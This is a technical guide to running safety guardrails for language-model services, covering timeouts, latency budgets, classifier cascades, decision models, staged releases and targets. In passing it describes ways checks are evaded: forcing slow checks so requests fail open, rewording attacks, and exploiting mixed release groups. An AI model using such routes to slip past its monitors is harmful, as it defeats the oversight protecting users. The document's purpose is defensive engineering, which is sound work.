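| Timeouts | Policy | Harmful requests stopped | Recall of the whole system | Harmless requests stopped | Share of harmless requests stopped |
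|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 900 | 90% | 1,998 | 0.2% |
| 1% of all requests, at random | Fail open | 891 | 89.1% | 1,978 | 0.2% |
| 1% of all requests, at random | Fail closed | 901 | 90.1% | 11,968 | 1.2% |
| 1% of all requests, but 20% of harmful ones | Fail open | 720 | 72% | 1,978 | 0.2% |
| 1% of all requests, but 20% of harmful ones | Fail closed | 920 | 92% | 11,778 | 1.2% |

If timeouts are random, failing closed blocks 999 harmless requests for each harmful one. If harmful requests time out far more often than harmless ones, it blocks only 49. An operator who thinks letting one harmful request through is as bad as refusing 100 harmless ones should therefore fail open in the first case and closed in the second.

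The length of the timeout also affects safety. If the operator sets it at the check's p99, about 1% of requests will time out. Bhavsar recommends failing open when a guardrail exceeds 200 milliseconds. With *Reflex-Guard*'s p99 of 326 milliseconds, more than 1% of requests would pass unchecked under that rule, and an attacker could try to get a request through by making the check slow. In the same guide, Bhavsar recommends that a safety guardrail fail closed when it times out, so the two recommendations conflict for a safety check that takes longer than 200 milliseconds.

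Some operators may not know which policy they have. In an app, code that logs an error and continues makes the guardrail fail open, while code that turns every error into a refusal makes it fail closed. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* argues that this choice is often an accident of how someone wrote the error handling. A hosted service may make the choice for its customers. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, documentation from around 2024 for its Azure OpenAI service, says that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the response includes an error message. An app that ignored that message would treat unchecked answers as safe.

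The choice has larger consequences in a full outage. If the example guardrail were down for 40 minutes, failing closed would refuse about 27,750 harmless requests, as many as two weeks of ordinary false positives, while failing open would let through about 25 harmful requests that the guardrail would normally catch. The blog post suggests a lighter backup check as a compromise. When a check takes longer than its p95, the service can also send a copy to another server, which adds about 5% to the number of calls. That helps when one server is slow, but a very long prompt will probably be slow on both.

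Timeouts can also distort the delay figures. If the service drops timed-out checks from its statistics, no recorded delay can exceed the timeout, so the p99 may look stable even as the guardrail gets slower. The operator should count these checks as taking at least as long as the timeout, and let a sample of them finish in the background to see how long they would have taken.

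## Deciding which checks fit before the model

Teams often want more checks than their latency budget allows. Suppose the example service gives its guardrails 150 milliseconds in total, and the team would like to run five checks on every request:

| Check | Delay |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 2 ms |
| Personal-data check, which redacts what it finds | 15 ms |
| Prompt-injection classifier | 40 ms |
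| Unsafe-content classifier | 60 ms |
| Language model as judge | 400 ms |

To keep the arithmetic simple, each check here always takes exactly this long.

### Three ways to arrange the checks

If the five checks run one after another, they take 517 milliseconds. If they all start together, the user still waits 400 milliseconds for the slowest one, the judge. The other four checks fit the budget whether they run in sequence or in parallel.

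The third option is to start the main model at the same time as the checks and hold its answer back until they have all passed. The user then waits for the model or the slowest check, whichever takes longer:

**added delay = slowest check − time to first token (or zero if the model is slower)**

With a model that takes 500 milliseconds to produce its first token, even the judge adds nothing.

| Arrangement | Delay from the first four checks | Delay from all five |
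|---|---|---|
| One after another, before the model | 117 ms | 517 ms |
| All together, before the model | 60 ms | 400 ms |
| All together, alongside the model | 0 ms | 0 ms |

The personal-data check can't run alongside the model, because the model should receive the redacted text. If another company hosts the classifiers, they should receive the redacted text too. A workable plan is to run the rules and the personal-data check first (17 milliseconds), then the two classifiers together (60 milliseconds), and then start the model and the judge at the same time. The guardrails add 77 milliseconds, and the judge finishes 100 milliseconds before the first token. The remaining 73 milliseconds of the budget leave room for slow requests or a check on the start of the answer.

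The order of checks in a sequence usually makes little difference, because nearly every request passes and so has to go through all of them. Putting the rules first only avoids running the later checks on requests that the rules block. That can still be worthwhile for a length limit like Uber's, which rejects 2.1% of traffic.

Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells request-routing software, warns that three guardrails in series can add several seconds. That is plausible for large models, but several checks can share most of their computation. SingGuard-NSFA, an open-source guardrail for AI agents, passes the text through a language model once, then runs a small classifier on the result for each kind of risk. By the developers' own figures, reported in Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), this takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per item, and the system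 stayed within its time limit even with tens of thousands of classifiers. If those figures hold up, false positives rather than the latency budget limit the number of checks.

### The cost of starting the model early

Starting the model before the safety check finishes wastes computation if the check rejects the request. LiteLLM, a tool for routing calls to language models, can run its judge before or during the main model call. A rejected request uses no main-model tokens if the judge runs first, but if the judge runs during the call, LiteLLM has to discard the model's result.

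On the example service, the guardrail fires on 2,898 requests a day, so the main model would waste at most about 0.29% of its work. Running the judge first would save that work but add 400 milliseconds to each of the other 997,102 requests. The waste would grow during an attack. In a campaign of 100,000 blocked jailbreak attempts, the main model would start work on every one.

The larger danger arises when the model can act, because holding back its answer doesn't stop it from sending an email or deleting a file before the verdict arrives. In the example, the judge finishes before the model has written anything, but a judge that sometimes takes three seconds leaves an agent enough time to write and run a command.

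The app therefore has to hold back actions as well as text, even actions that look harmless. A web search, for example, can send private data to an outside server in its search terms. If the app can't hold back actions, the check has to finish before the model starts.

### What a check catches on its own

A check that fits the latency budget must also prevent enough harm to justify its false positives. Only harm that the other checks would miss counts, so a check with high recall can still add little protection.

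Suppose the team wants to add a second detector to the example guardrail. It catches 800 of the day's 1,000 harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.2%, so it seems nearly as good as the guardrail itself. But the guardrail already catches 780 of those 800. If the two make independent mistakes on harmless requests, the detector changes the totals like this:

| | Guardrail alone | With the second detector | Change |
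|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 900 | 920 | +20 |
| False positives | 1,998 | 3,992 | +1,994 |

The detector would add about 100 false positives for each extra harmful request it catches. Lowering the existing guardrail's threshold to the stricter setting would catch 50 more harmful requests, with 60 false positives for each, so the team would do better to do that and leave the detector out. The answer could change if the 20 requests the detector would catch were unusually serious, such as attempts to steal customer records.

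To measure this, the operator can run the detector in shadow mode and review only the requests that it flags and the guardrail passes, about 2,014 a day. A random sample of 400 would contain about four harmful requests, which implies between 5 and 52 additional catches a day. That range is wide, but even its upper end is far below 800.

Operators can use the same count to decide whether to keep an existing check, but they should remove only one check at a time. Two nearly identical detectors would each catch almost nothing that the other misses, but removing both could let hundreds of harmful requests through.

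Removing a check doesn't always save time either. When the two classifiers run in parallel, dropping the 40-millisecond one saves no time because the user still waits 60 milliseconds for the other. Whether to keep it then depends on the harm it prevents, the mistakes it makes and its running cost.

Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, goes further in a guide and argues that blocking a real user is often worse than the harm a guardrail prevents. This is plausible for a check that stops a travel assistant from writing poems, but much less so for one that stops it from revealing another customer's itinerary.

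### Combined false positives and the 41% claim

Suppose each of the five checks has a false positive rate of 0.2% and any one of them can block a request. If their mistakes are independent, the share of harmless requests that at least one check blocks is:

**1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵ = 1.0%**

That is about 9,950 people a day if each sends one request, compared with 1,998 for a single check. Independent errors are close to the worst case, as they are across the steps of a session. If all five checks made their mistakes on the same requests, the total would be only 0.2%. Five independent checks would each need a rate of about 0.04% or less to keep the total at 0.2%.

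In SingGuard-NSFA's design, extra checks add almost no latency, so false positives limit the number of checks before latency does. SingGuard-NSFA lists 185 risk variants. If each variant had its own check with a 0.2% false positive rate, and the checks' errors were independent, together they would block 31% of harmless requests.

Five stacked guardrails will block 41% of legitimate traffic (1 − 0.9⁵) if each has a 10% false positive rate and their mistakes are independent. The 41% figure is commonly claimed for checks with 90% accuracy, but a check's accuracy can differ from one minus its false positive rate.

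Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so it mixes false positives with misses. How much of each it contains depends on the test. Suppose half of the test requests are harmful, as is common in benchmarks:

| Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy on a balanced test | Harmless requests blocked by five independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.2% | 0.2% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 41% |
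| 100% | 20% | 90% | 67% |

Of the three checks described as "90% accurate", only the middle one is. Even for that one, the share of blocked requests could be anywhere from 10% to 50% if the mistakes aren't independent.

Almost every request in live traffic is harmless, so a guardrail's accuracy there is close to one minus its false positive rate. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a guardrail. The example guardrail is 99.79% accurate on its traffic, while one that never fires would be 99.9% accurate.

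### How a cascade cuts the cost

A cascade avoids much of this because its first check escalates requests instead of blocking them. Suppose the example guardrail uses a lightweight classifier to escalate 5% of requests to a judge, and only the judge can block requests. The classifier escalates 50,000 requests a day, including 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If the judge blocks 900 of those 950, the guardrail has its usual 90% recall.

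The judge sees 49,050 harmless requests and could wrongly block 4% of them without pushing the guardrail's false positive rate above 0.2%. It also runs on 50,000 requests instead of a million. The cost per request is:

**average cost = cost of the first check + share escalated × cost of the second**

Recall can't exceed 95% because the classifier doesn't escalate 50 of the harmful requests. A better judge couldn't catch them, since it receives only the requests that the classifier escalates.

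Anthropic's guardrail against weapons misuse shows how far the savings can go. Cunningham and colleagues built four versions and compared their computing costs, setting the last-generation system at 100:

| System | What does the checking | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One classifier on the prompt and a smaller one on the response | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | The larger model reads the prompt and response together | 150 |
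| Two-stage cascade | A smaller classifier on all traffic, a larger one on about 10% | 27.8 |
| Final system | A probe on all traffic, a classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the last-generation one, not 3.5% as much as the main model. The original 2025 guardrail added about 23% to the main model's compute. If the last-generation version in this comparison added the same amount, the final system would add less than 1%.

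Most of the drop from 150 to 27.8 came from a newer classifier and faster software, which together accounted for a threefold reduction. The cascade accounted for the remaining factor of roughly two. Its first stage was about a third the size of the second but ran on everything, so it used 77% of the computing power.

The overhead next fell from 27.8 to 3.5 points because the first stage was changed to need almost no computation. The larger classifier had accounted for 6.4 of the 27.8 points while checking a tenth of the traffic. At that rate, checking 5.5% adds 3.5 points, which is the final system's entire reported overhead. For one 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

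The final system also keeps the probe's opinion after it escalates an exchange. Both stages produce a logit, a score that is zero when harm and no harm look equally likely and rises as harm looks likelier. The system combines them as follows:

**final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit**

If the probe gives 2 (a probability of about 88%) and the classifier gives −3 (about 5%), the final score is −0.25, or about 44%. Using both scores helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, a similar cascade that averaged the two logits let fewer attacks through than the classifier did when it checked everything alone. This is weaker evidence than live red-teaming because the set of attacks was fixed.

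A probe needs access to the main model's activations, which companies that use a model through an API usually don't have. It also can't stop a request before the main model starts, because the activations don't exist until then.

### The delay that a cascade leaves

Cascades reduce the average delay much more than the delay of the slowest requests. If the example service sends 5% of requests to its 400-millisecond judge and makes them wait for the result, the judge adds an average of 20 milliseconds per request. But the p99 includes the full 400 milliseconds, because more than 1% of requests go through the judge. On a dashboard that shows only averages, the judge would appear to fit easily within the 150-millisecond budget.

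A 50-step agent session with one check per step would spend an average of one second waiting for the judge. If escalations were independent, 92% of sessions would escalate to the judge at least once.

One solution is to make the first stage more selective. At its stricter threshold, the example's classifier fires on 5,945 requests a day, 950 of them harmful. If it escalated those requests instead of blocking them, the judge would receive as many harmful requests as before, but only 0.6% of traffic would wait for it. The p99 would then stay within the budget as long as no more than another 0.4% of requests were slow for other reasons.

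The people who wait would still notice the delay, and some groups would wait more often than others. If escalations were as uneven as the false positives in the earlier example, security engineers would go through the slow check 100 times as often as everyone else.

The other solution is to run the judge alongside the model for escalated requests. If the model produces its first token after 500 milliseconds, the 400-millisecond judge adds no delay. If a faster model starts answering after 250 milliseconds, the judge adds 150 milliseconds to 5% of requests. This brings the guardrails' delay for those requests to 227 milliseconds, which exceeds the budget again.

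A sudden rise in escalations can also slow the judge down. If an attack or a new prompt template doubled the escalation rate to 10%, the judge would receive twice as many calls even though the service's traffic had barely changed. The escalation rate therefore needs its own alert.

### Decision models

A new kind of model, called a decision model, could make the judge fast enough to run before the main model. It takes a text and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating any text. Developers can state the question in plain language, as they would for a judge, and don't have to train a classifier for each new policy.

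The startup TypeSafe AI introduced the first widely known decision engine, Jev, in September 2026. OpenAI, AWS and Cloudflare had announced their own by October 1, according to Goldstuck's *Decision engines are the next big hype*. Jev costs $42 per billion input tokens. If the example's requests averaged 1,000 tokens, checking all of them would cost $42 a day, compared with $4,000 for the input alone with GPT-5.6 Sol.

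Cloudflare reports about 39 milliseconds for its own Clef-flash and 524 for Jev. In the example, Clef-flash would fit alongside the two classifiers, while Jev would be slower than the judge it replaced. Cloudflare has an interest in that comparison, so an operator should time both from the servers that would call them.

Red Hat's test is closer to the choice operators face about whether to replace a guardrail they already have. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev, a newcomer, with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat offers AI software to businesses, so it has an interest in the result.

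Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* reports results for a similar task, detecting malicious email. The company tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on hard cases from its work. It measured how many attacks each model caught at a threshold where 99% of its alarms were correct. Most models caught only a small fraction. OpenAI's Decisions API caught many more attacks than the same underlying model prompted as an ordinary language model with low reasoning effort, although the two had similar average precision across all thresholds.

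The best result came from a small open model that Abnormal fine-tuned for about $200. Fine-tuning raised the share of attacks it caught from 7% to 66%. The best general-purpose model caught 50%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that either could be better. Fine-tuning also made the model worse at naming the type of attack, and its score on that question fell from 68 to 37.

The 99% precision assumes that half of all email is malicious. On the example service, where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same detector would have a precision of about 9%. That could be enough for the first stage of a cascade, but it would be a poor basis for automatic blocking.

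Abnormal, an email security company, doesn't plan to run decision models on every email. Its existing detection costs about a cent per thousand emails, compared with $52 for the most expensive model in the test. Decision models cost cents per thousand, but the company says even a small one would need more AI chips than it could easily get, so it would put them behind cheaper filters. Abnormal has a reason to present its own fine-tuned model well, but its conclusion about capacity is more convincing because it limits where that model could be used.

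Decision models also need a threshold. Saha (2026) reports in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave it at the default of 0.50 without checking whether that suits the task. For a cascade's first stage, 0.50 on a calibrated score would usually be far too high. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false positives should block at a probability of about 1%, and the threshold for escalating should be lower still, because escalating a harmless request does much less harm than blocking it.

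### DoorDash's SafeChat

SafeChat checks messages between DoorDash's customers and its couriers. Both parties are people, so there is no main model whose delay could hide the time the check takes. The service has to decide on each message before delivering it.

*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes two versions of DoorDash's moderation system. The first had three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model checked the rest, and a slower one judged the 0.2% that still looked unsafe. After several months, the team used about 10 million records from this system to train its own classifier, which replaced the first two layers.

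The slow model scores each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. The scores let DoorDash match its response to the severity, which a yes-or-no answer wouldn't. The company can censor a swear word, block an insult, or block a threat and offer the recipient a free cancellation.

In a later talk, also called *SafeChat* and published by InfoQ in August 2026, Pereira explains why the team didn't send every message to a language model. DoorDash handles over 4 million messages a day, and language model calls take 2 to 10 seconds on average. The team required its own classifier to answer within 100 milliseconds at p90.

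The two accounts give different pictures of the cascade:

| | Blog post, October 2025 | Talk, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that reach the slow model | 0.2% | Less than 10% |
| Calls to the slow model, at 4 million messages a day | About 8,000 | Up to 400,000 |
| Delay from the first layer | Under 300 ms for most messages | Required to be under 100 ms at p90 |
| Delay from the slow model | Up to 3 s | 2 to 10 s on average |

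The first row matters most for latency. At 0.2%, the slow model wouldn't affect the p99, but at several percent it would push the p99 into seconds. The figures may describe different periods, and the higher one may be a loose upper bound. According to the description of a later QCon AI talk, *After It Works*, about 90% of content never reaches the expensive layer in Alchemy, the general moderation platform that grew out of SafeChat. But Alchemy also handles other kinds of content.

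The 0.2% is also hard to reconcile with the talk's statement that a small single-digit percentage of messages were unsafe. If 1% are unsafe, a first layer that escalates only 0.2% must miss at least four fifths of them. The 1% may be too high, since it comes from a moderation service that Pereira says has low precision, or the team may have changed what it counts as unsafe. Any operator can make the same comparison, because a cascade has to escalate at least as much traffic as the harmful traffic it is meant to catch.

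Pereira describes a first-layer classifier that cleared abuse as safe when some users wrote it in abbreviations. The language model might have understood the abbreviations, but it never received those messages. The team learned of the problem from safety staff and had to retrain the classifier.

DoorDash reports that incidents fell by about half after the launch. The figure covers low- and medium-severity incidents in the blog post, and incidents driven by verbal abuse in the talk. A drop in incidents is more useful to know than a test score, but this one comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group or published counts, reported by the engineer who leads the team. Neither source includes the number of harmless messages SafeChat blocked.

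### What runs before, during and after the model

A check should run before the model if it changes what the model reads, or if harm could happen before the verdict and the app can't prevent it. Quick checks can also run before the model if their combined delay fits the latency budget and each one catches enough that the others miss. In the example service, the rules, the personal-data check and the two classifiers run before the model.

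A slower check on the input should run while the model works, and the system should hold back the answer and all actions until the check returns a verdict. To save money, the slower check can run only on requests that a cheaper check flags as suspicious. The example's judge should run at this stage, as should probes and checks that process the answer piece by piece.

Work that doesn't need to stop the current answer can run afterward, including grading fires, searching for misses and looking for attacks spread over several conversations. *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, on Hamel's Blog, makes a similar distinction and allows a language model to judge live requests only if it meets the latency and reliability targets. Pereira prefers to run checks in the background when their verdict doesn't decide whether to deliver something. On phone calls, DoorDash can only end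 the call and limit further contact, because the recipient has already heard the words by the time the system has analysed them.

An agent's actions need a separate check just before they happen, and that check can have a much larger latency budget than one that runs on every chat message. Few users would mind waiting 400 milliseconds for a judge before an agent deletes a database, but a judge that slow can't run before every chat message.

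## Releasing a changed guardrail and setting targets

Suppose the example's team retrains its guardrail, and the new version fires on 2,300 requests a day instead of 2,898. The 598 missing fires could all be false positives, or they could be two thirds of the harmful requests the old version caught. A staged release lets the team find out which before the new version handles every user's requests.

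### The stages of a release

| Stage | What the team can learn | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression set | Whether the new version fails on cases the old one handled | How common such cases are in live traffic |
| Replay of stored traffic | Where the two versions disagree on real requests | Delay under live load |
| Shadow mode | Disagreements and delay on current traffic | How users and attackers react to the new blocks |
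| Small share of live traffic | Retries, appeals and complaints | Whether rare harms have become more common |
| Full release | Behaviour at full load | What the old version would have done, unless it keeps running in shadow mode |

At Uber, Pal and colleagues use three sets of test cases: clear-cut behaviours that every version must get right, attacks and hard boundary cases, and samples of live traffic. A new policy must pass all three, so a gain on one can't offset a loss on another. They exclude the cases that prompted a change from the sets used to test it, and keep near-duplicates or variants from one attack campaign together on one side of that split.

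Their benchmark results show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. The researchers split the benchmark into three parts and scored each version of the policy on a part that hadn't influenced it. From the second version to the third, accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.7% and wrong approvals fell from 5.1% to 2.7% of forbidden messages, but wrong blocks rose from 2.7% to 3.9% of legitimate ones. Each part had only about 330 messages of each kind, so the differences amount to eight fewer wrong approvals and four more wrong blocks. Either change could be due to chance, especially since the two versions were tested on different messages.

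A fixed test set also can't adapt to the guardrail. Pal and colleagues therefore had AI models attack their guardrail, giving the models several turns to retry after a failure. The guardrail blocked over 85% of the most capable model's attacks, even when that model had the full list of permitted requests. But the attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of first-turn attacks, so an attacker that doesn't refuse might succeed more often.

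Replay covers a week of real requests quickly, but those conversations took place under the old guardrail. Shadow mode has the same limitation. If the new version would have blocked the third message, the user might never have sent the fourth. If the old version blocked a prompt, the main model never wrote a response, so a new output check has nothing to evaluate.

### What shadow mode leaves out

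Shadow mode blocks nobody, so it can't show which users would reword a request, appeal or leave if they were blocked. It also gives attackers no feedback to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness separately, with paid attackers.

Users also change their behavior when a guardrail becomes more lenient. For instance, Anthropic's tests of its August biology update couldn't account for biologists who had given up on Fable 5 coming back with harder questions. Fallbacks in production could therefore drop by much less than the 85% seen in testing, even if the classifier worked exactly as it did there.

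A shadow check can take down the service. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes a firewall rule that Cloudflare released in "simulate" mode, in which rules run on real traffic but block nothing. A badly written text pattern in the rule used up the processors handling web traffic worldwide, causing a 27-minute outage. Cloudflare's tests had checked that its rules blocked attacks and let ordinary requests through, but not how much processing power they used. A guardrail in shadow mode should run on separate hardware or have a hard limit on its resources, and the service should keep running if the guardrail crashes.

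The next stage enforces the new version for a small share of users. On 1% of the example's traffic, it would fire about 23 times a day, 14 of them mistakenly. In a week it would make about 97 wrongful blocks, enough to notice if most of those users give up, but only five or six misses, far too few to show whether recall has changed.

The team should assign each account to one version. If it assigned each request at random, a blocked user could resend the same text and might reach the other version. Even then, an attacker with an account in each group gets through whenever either version misses, so the mixed stage shouldn't last longer than necessary.

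A team can release a changed guardrail to a low-risk group first to catch crashes, then to a random group to measure errors. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, an account of the company's reforms after two outages in late 2025, describes one system that now receives changes in stages, starting with free customers. This order limits the damage from a crash, but the first stage gives a poor estimate of the false positive rate because free users may ask different things from paying ones.

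### Reviewing the disagreements

Both the old and new versions fire on 2,000 requests. Only the old version fires on another 898, and only the new one fires on another 300. When the versions make the same decision on a request, they are both right or both wrong, so the whole difference in their errors lies in the 1,198 requests on which they disagree, and reviewers can ignore the other 998,802.

Suppose they label every disputed request, without knowing which version fired on it. The table also includes the true values for the undisputed requests, which the reviewers wouldn't know:

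| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old version fires | 40 | 858 | 898 |
| Only the new version fires | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Both fire | 860 | 1,140 | 2,000 |
| Neither fires | 40 | 996,762 | 996,802 |

The new version catches 60 harmful requests that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one caught, a net gain of 20. It also removes 858 false positives and adds 240, a net reduction of 618. Reviewing all 1,198 of these requests at one a minute takes about 20 hours.

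Reviewing separate samples of each version's fires would be much less efficient. With 400 fires from each version, the estimated gain would be 20 catches, plus or minus about 160, so the team couldn't tell which version catches more. Spending the same 800 reviews on disputed requests would reduce the margin of error to 13 catches.

McNemar's test shows whether a difference like this could be chance. It uses only the requests that one version got right and the other got wrong:

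**statistic = (errors only the old version made − errors only the new version made)² ÷ (sum of the two)**

If the versions are equally accurate, the result will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For harmless requests, the result is (858 − 240)² ÷ 1,098, or 348, so the fall in false positives is real. For harmful requests, it is (60 − 40)² ÷ 100, or 4.0, which is barely significant. An exact version of the test, which treats each disputed request as a coin toss, gives a 5.7% chance of a split at least this uneven. So one day of data is not quite enough to claim better recall, but it makes a serious loss of recall unlikely.

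The team should test harmful and harmless requests separately. If the 40 and 60 were swapped, the new version would catch 20 fewer harmful requests a day, yet a combined test would still strongly favour it because of the 618 false positives. The team should also merge retries before testing, because the test assumes that requests are independent.

Disagreements show how two versions differ, but not how good either one is. Both versions wrongly block the same 1,140 harmless requests and miss the same 40 harmful ones, so these errors don't appear as disagreements. The team still needs to sample fires and passes to find them.

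### How Uber releases a policy change

Uber's guardrail follows written lists of what each agent may and may not do, so most updates change those lists rather than the model. According to Pal and colleagues, engineers edit a copy of a policy, never the running version, and test it offline. An independent reviewer must approve the change before it goes live.

The approved copy then runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and the team compares its decisions with those of the active policy. If it passes, it starts blocking on a limited share of traffic before it replaces the active policy. The same frozen copy goes through every stage, so the policy that reaches users is the one the team tested. If something goes wrong, the team keeps or restores the old policy.

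Pal and colleagues use block rates and disagreements to choose what to investigate, but don't treat them as error rates, and they warn against mistaking agreement with the active policy for ground truth. In the example, someone who assumed the old version was always right would count 1,198 errors by the new one on the disputed requests, when it made only 280. They would count no errors by a new version that copied every mistake of the old one.

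### Rolling back

Before the release, the team should decide what would make it restore the old version, such as a failed test on an obviously harmful request, and keep that version ready to run. During Cloudflare's 2019 outage, the rollback plan required two full builds of the firewall software, which took too long. Engineers decided to switch off the whole firewall instead, but the outage had locked them out of their control panel.

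The switch used to turn off a guardrail can also fail. Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on December 5, 2025 that began when engineers disabled an internal tool for testing firewall rules. They used an emergency switch that had worked many times but had never been used on this type of rule, and it triggered an old bug. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of the company's web traffic. The switch took effect everywhere within seconds, so there was no early rollout stage in which to catch the fault.

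Cloudflare says it now releases most configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. If a system can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. That is usually better for a guardrail than letting everything through or refusing everything.

Rolling back a guardrail also restores its old weaknesses, including any publicly known bypass that the new version fixed. The team can keep such a bypass closed by releasing the fix as a separate rule that stays active whichever version is running.

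Some fixes are too urgent to spend a week in shadow mode. After its 2019 outage, Cloudflare decided to release firewall rules in stages but keep a fast route for active attacks. The rule that caused the outage wasn't urgent, but the procedure had allowed any rule to be released everywhere at once. Even on the fast route, a changed guardrail should be tested on the regression set and run for a few minutes on a small share of traffic.

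### Targets with a named denominator

Each target should state what it is a share of. These targets for the example service are illustrative:

| Target | Denominator | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All requests that enter the service | At least 99.9% each day, overall and for the longest prompts |
| False positive rate | Harmless requests, with retries merged | Below 0.25% each week |
| Recall on known-bad tests | The 200 fixed harmful test requests | At least 180 caught, including every easy one |
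| p99 delay | All requests, with the guardrails' delays added together | Below 150 ms each hour |
| Time to fix a bypass | Each confirmed report | Contained within a day, fixed within two weeks |

Coverage of 99.9% still allows 1,000 unchecked requests a day, the same as the number of harmful requests the service receives, so the goal also applies to long prompts separately.

The false positive rate is an estimate, so the team should compare the whole interval with the target. In the example, the 400 weekly reviews give an interval of 0.19% to 0.21%, which clearly meets the target. An interval of 0.22% to 0.26% would be inconclusive, and the team should then label more fires. An interval of 0.26% to 0.30% would mean the guardrail had missed its target.

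If a guardrail catches 180 of 200 test requests, its recall on that set is exactly 90%. The 95% interval for its recall on similar requests is about 85% to 93%. To support a claim that recall on such requests is above 90%, the guardrail would have to catch at least 189 of the 200.

Time to fix needs a clear start and end. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) describes Fable 5's 19-day suspension. According to the Miami Herald, a government testing centre also examined the new safeguards before the suspension ended, so its length doesn't show how long the fix took. An operator could start the clock when a report arrives, record when users can no longer exploit the bypass, and stop the clock when the permanent fix covers all traffic. The fix should also work on reworded versions of the attack.

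Percentages are not very informative with only a handful of bypasses a year, so the team should set a deadline for each case and list the cases that missed it.

### Error budgets and severe misses

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, base decisions on error budgets. If a service aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully, the other 0.1% is its budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a sample policy from Google. A service with 1,000,000 requests in four weeks may fail on 1,000 of them. If it fails on more, the team stops all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. The team must also conduct a written investigation of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

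This works well for false positives. At 0.25% of harmless requests, the example service has a four-week budget of 69,930 wrongful blocks, and the current guardrail uses about 55,900. If a new prompt template doubled the false positive rate, the extra blocks would use up the remaining 14,000 in a week. Engineers can count failed requests in a log, but they have to estimate wrongful blocks from reviews. With 400 reviews a week, the estimated four-week total is accurate to within about 1,800, which is good enough.

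Misses are different because they vary widely in severity. The example guardrail misses about 2,800 harmful requests in four weeks. If the budget were 3,000 and one miss gave someone real help with a biological weapon, that miss would use 0.03% of the budget and the dashboard would stay green. Good results on other days don't offset a miss like that, so every severe miss needs an investigation, even when the total is within budget.

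A release freeze can also be the wrong response. Thurgood's policy makes sense partly because changes cause roughly 70% of the outages it describes. When recall falls because attackers have found a new technique, the guardrail needs a change, and a freeze would help the attackers. Unused budget is also harder to interpret for a guardrail. A team with few outages can risk more in a release, but a month with few known misses may only mean that other misses went undetected.

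### A dashboard for the example service

An alert does little good if nobody knows who should respond. FeatBit's *Monitor AI Guardrails for Latency, Cost, Quality, and Safety* recommends writing down an owner and an action for each signal before a release reaches users. It also suggests responses short of a full rollback, such as pausing the release or excluding one group of users. FeatBit sells software for controlling releases, but the advice doesn't depend on its product.

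| Signal | Normal | Act when | Owner | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.95% | Below 99.9% for an hour | On-call engineer | Find which routes or prompt lengths go unchecked |
| Fire rate per request | 0.29% | Outside its control limits | On-call engineer | Check recent releases and run the known-bad tests |
| Known-bad tests | 180 of 200 | Below 180, or any easy one passes | Guardrail engineer | Roll back if a release caused it |
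| False positive rate | 0.19–0.21% | Whole interval above 0.25% | Policy lead | Find the topics with the most mistakes |
| Worst-affected group | 10% (security engineers) | Whole interval above 12% | Policy lead | Review more of that group's fires |
| p99 delay | 120 ms | Above 150 ms for 15 minutes | On-call engineer | Add capacity |
| Reported bypass or severe miss | None open | Any report | Security lead | Reproduce it and block the route |

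A change in the fire rate calls for investigation first, while a failed easy test can justify an immediate rollback.

If the team releases the new version, the normal fire rate becomes 0.23%, and the team has to adjust the control limits to match. It should keep the targets the same, or each release could lower the standard for the next one without anyone noticing.

### How single targets get gamed

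A team with a target for a low fire rate can bring the rate to zero by switching the guardrail off, which would let all 1,000 harmful requests through. A team that reports "threats blocked" has an incentive to raise the fire rate. At the very strict threshold from the earlier example, the guardrail would block 12,869 requests a day, over four times as many as now, but only 80 of the additional blocks would stop harmful requests.

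Other targets have similar shortcuts:

| Target on its own | Easy way to meet it | Measure to pair it with |
|---|---|---|
| Low false positive rate | Raise the threshold | Recall on known-bad tests and new attacks |
| High recall on known-bad tests | Train on the test requests | Recall on attacks the developers haven't seen |
| Low p99 delay | Cut slow checks off early and let the requests through | Coverage |
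| Short time to fix | Block only the reported wording | Success rate of reworded attacks |
| No severe misses | Stop looking for them | Hours of red-teaming and number of passes reviewed |

A policy change can also improve a figure without anyone meaning to cheat, as Anthropic's new cybersecurity policy did for Fable 5.1. Suppose the operator decides that 300 of the 900 harmful requests the old guardrail caught are acceptable. Under the new policy, the old guardrail makes 2,298 false positives a day. An otherwise identical version that stops firing on those 300 makes 1,998, so the operator can report a 13% drop. An operator can separate the effect of the policy from that of the classifier by having reviewers label the disputed requests under both policies.

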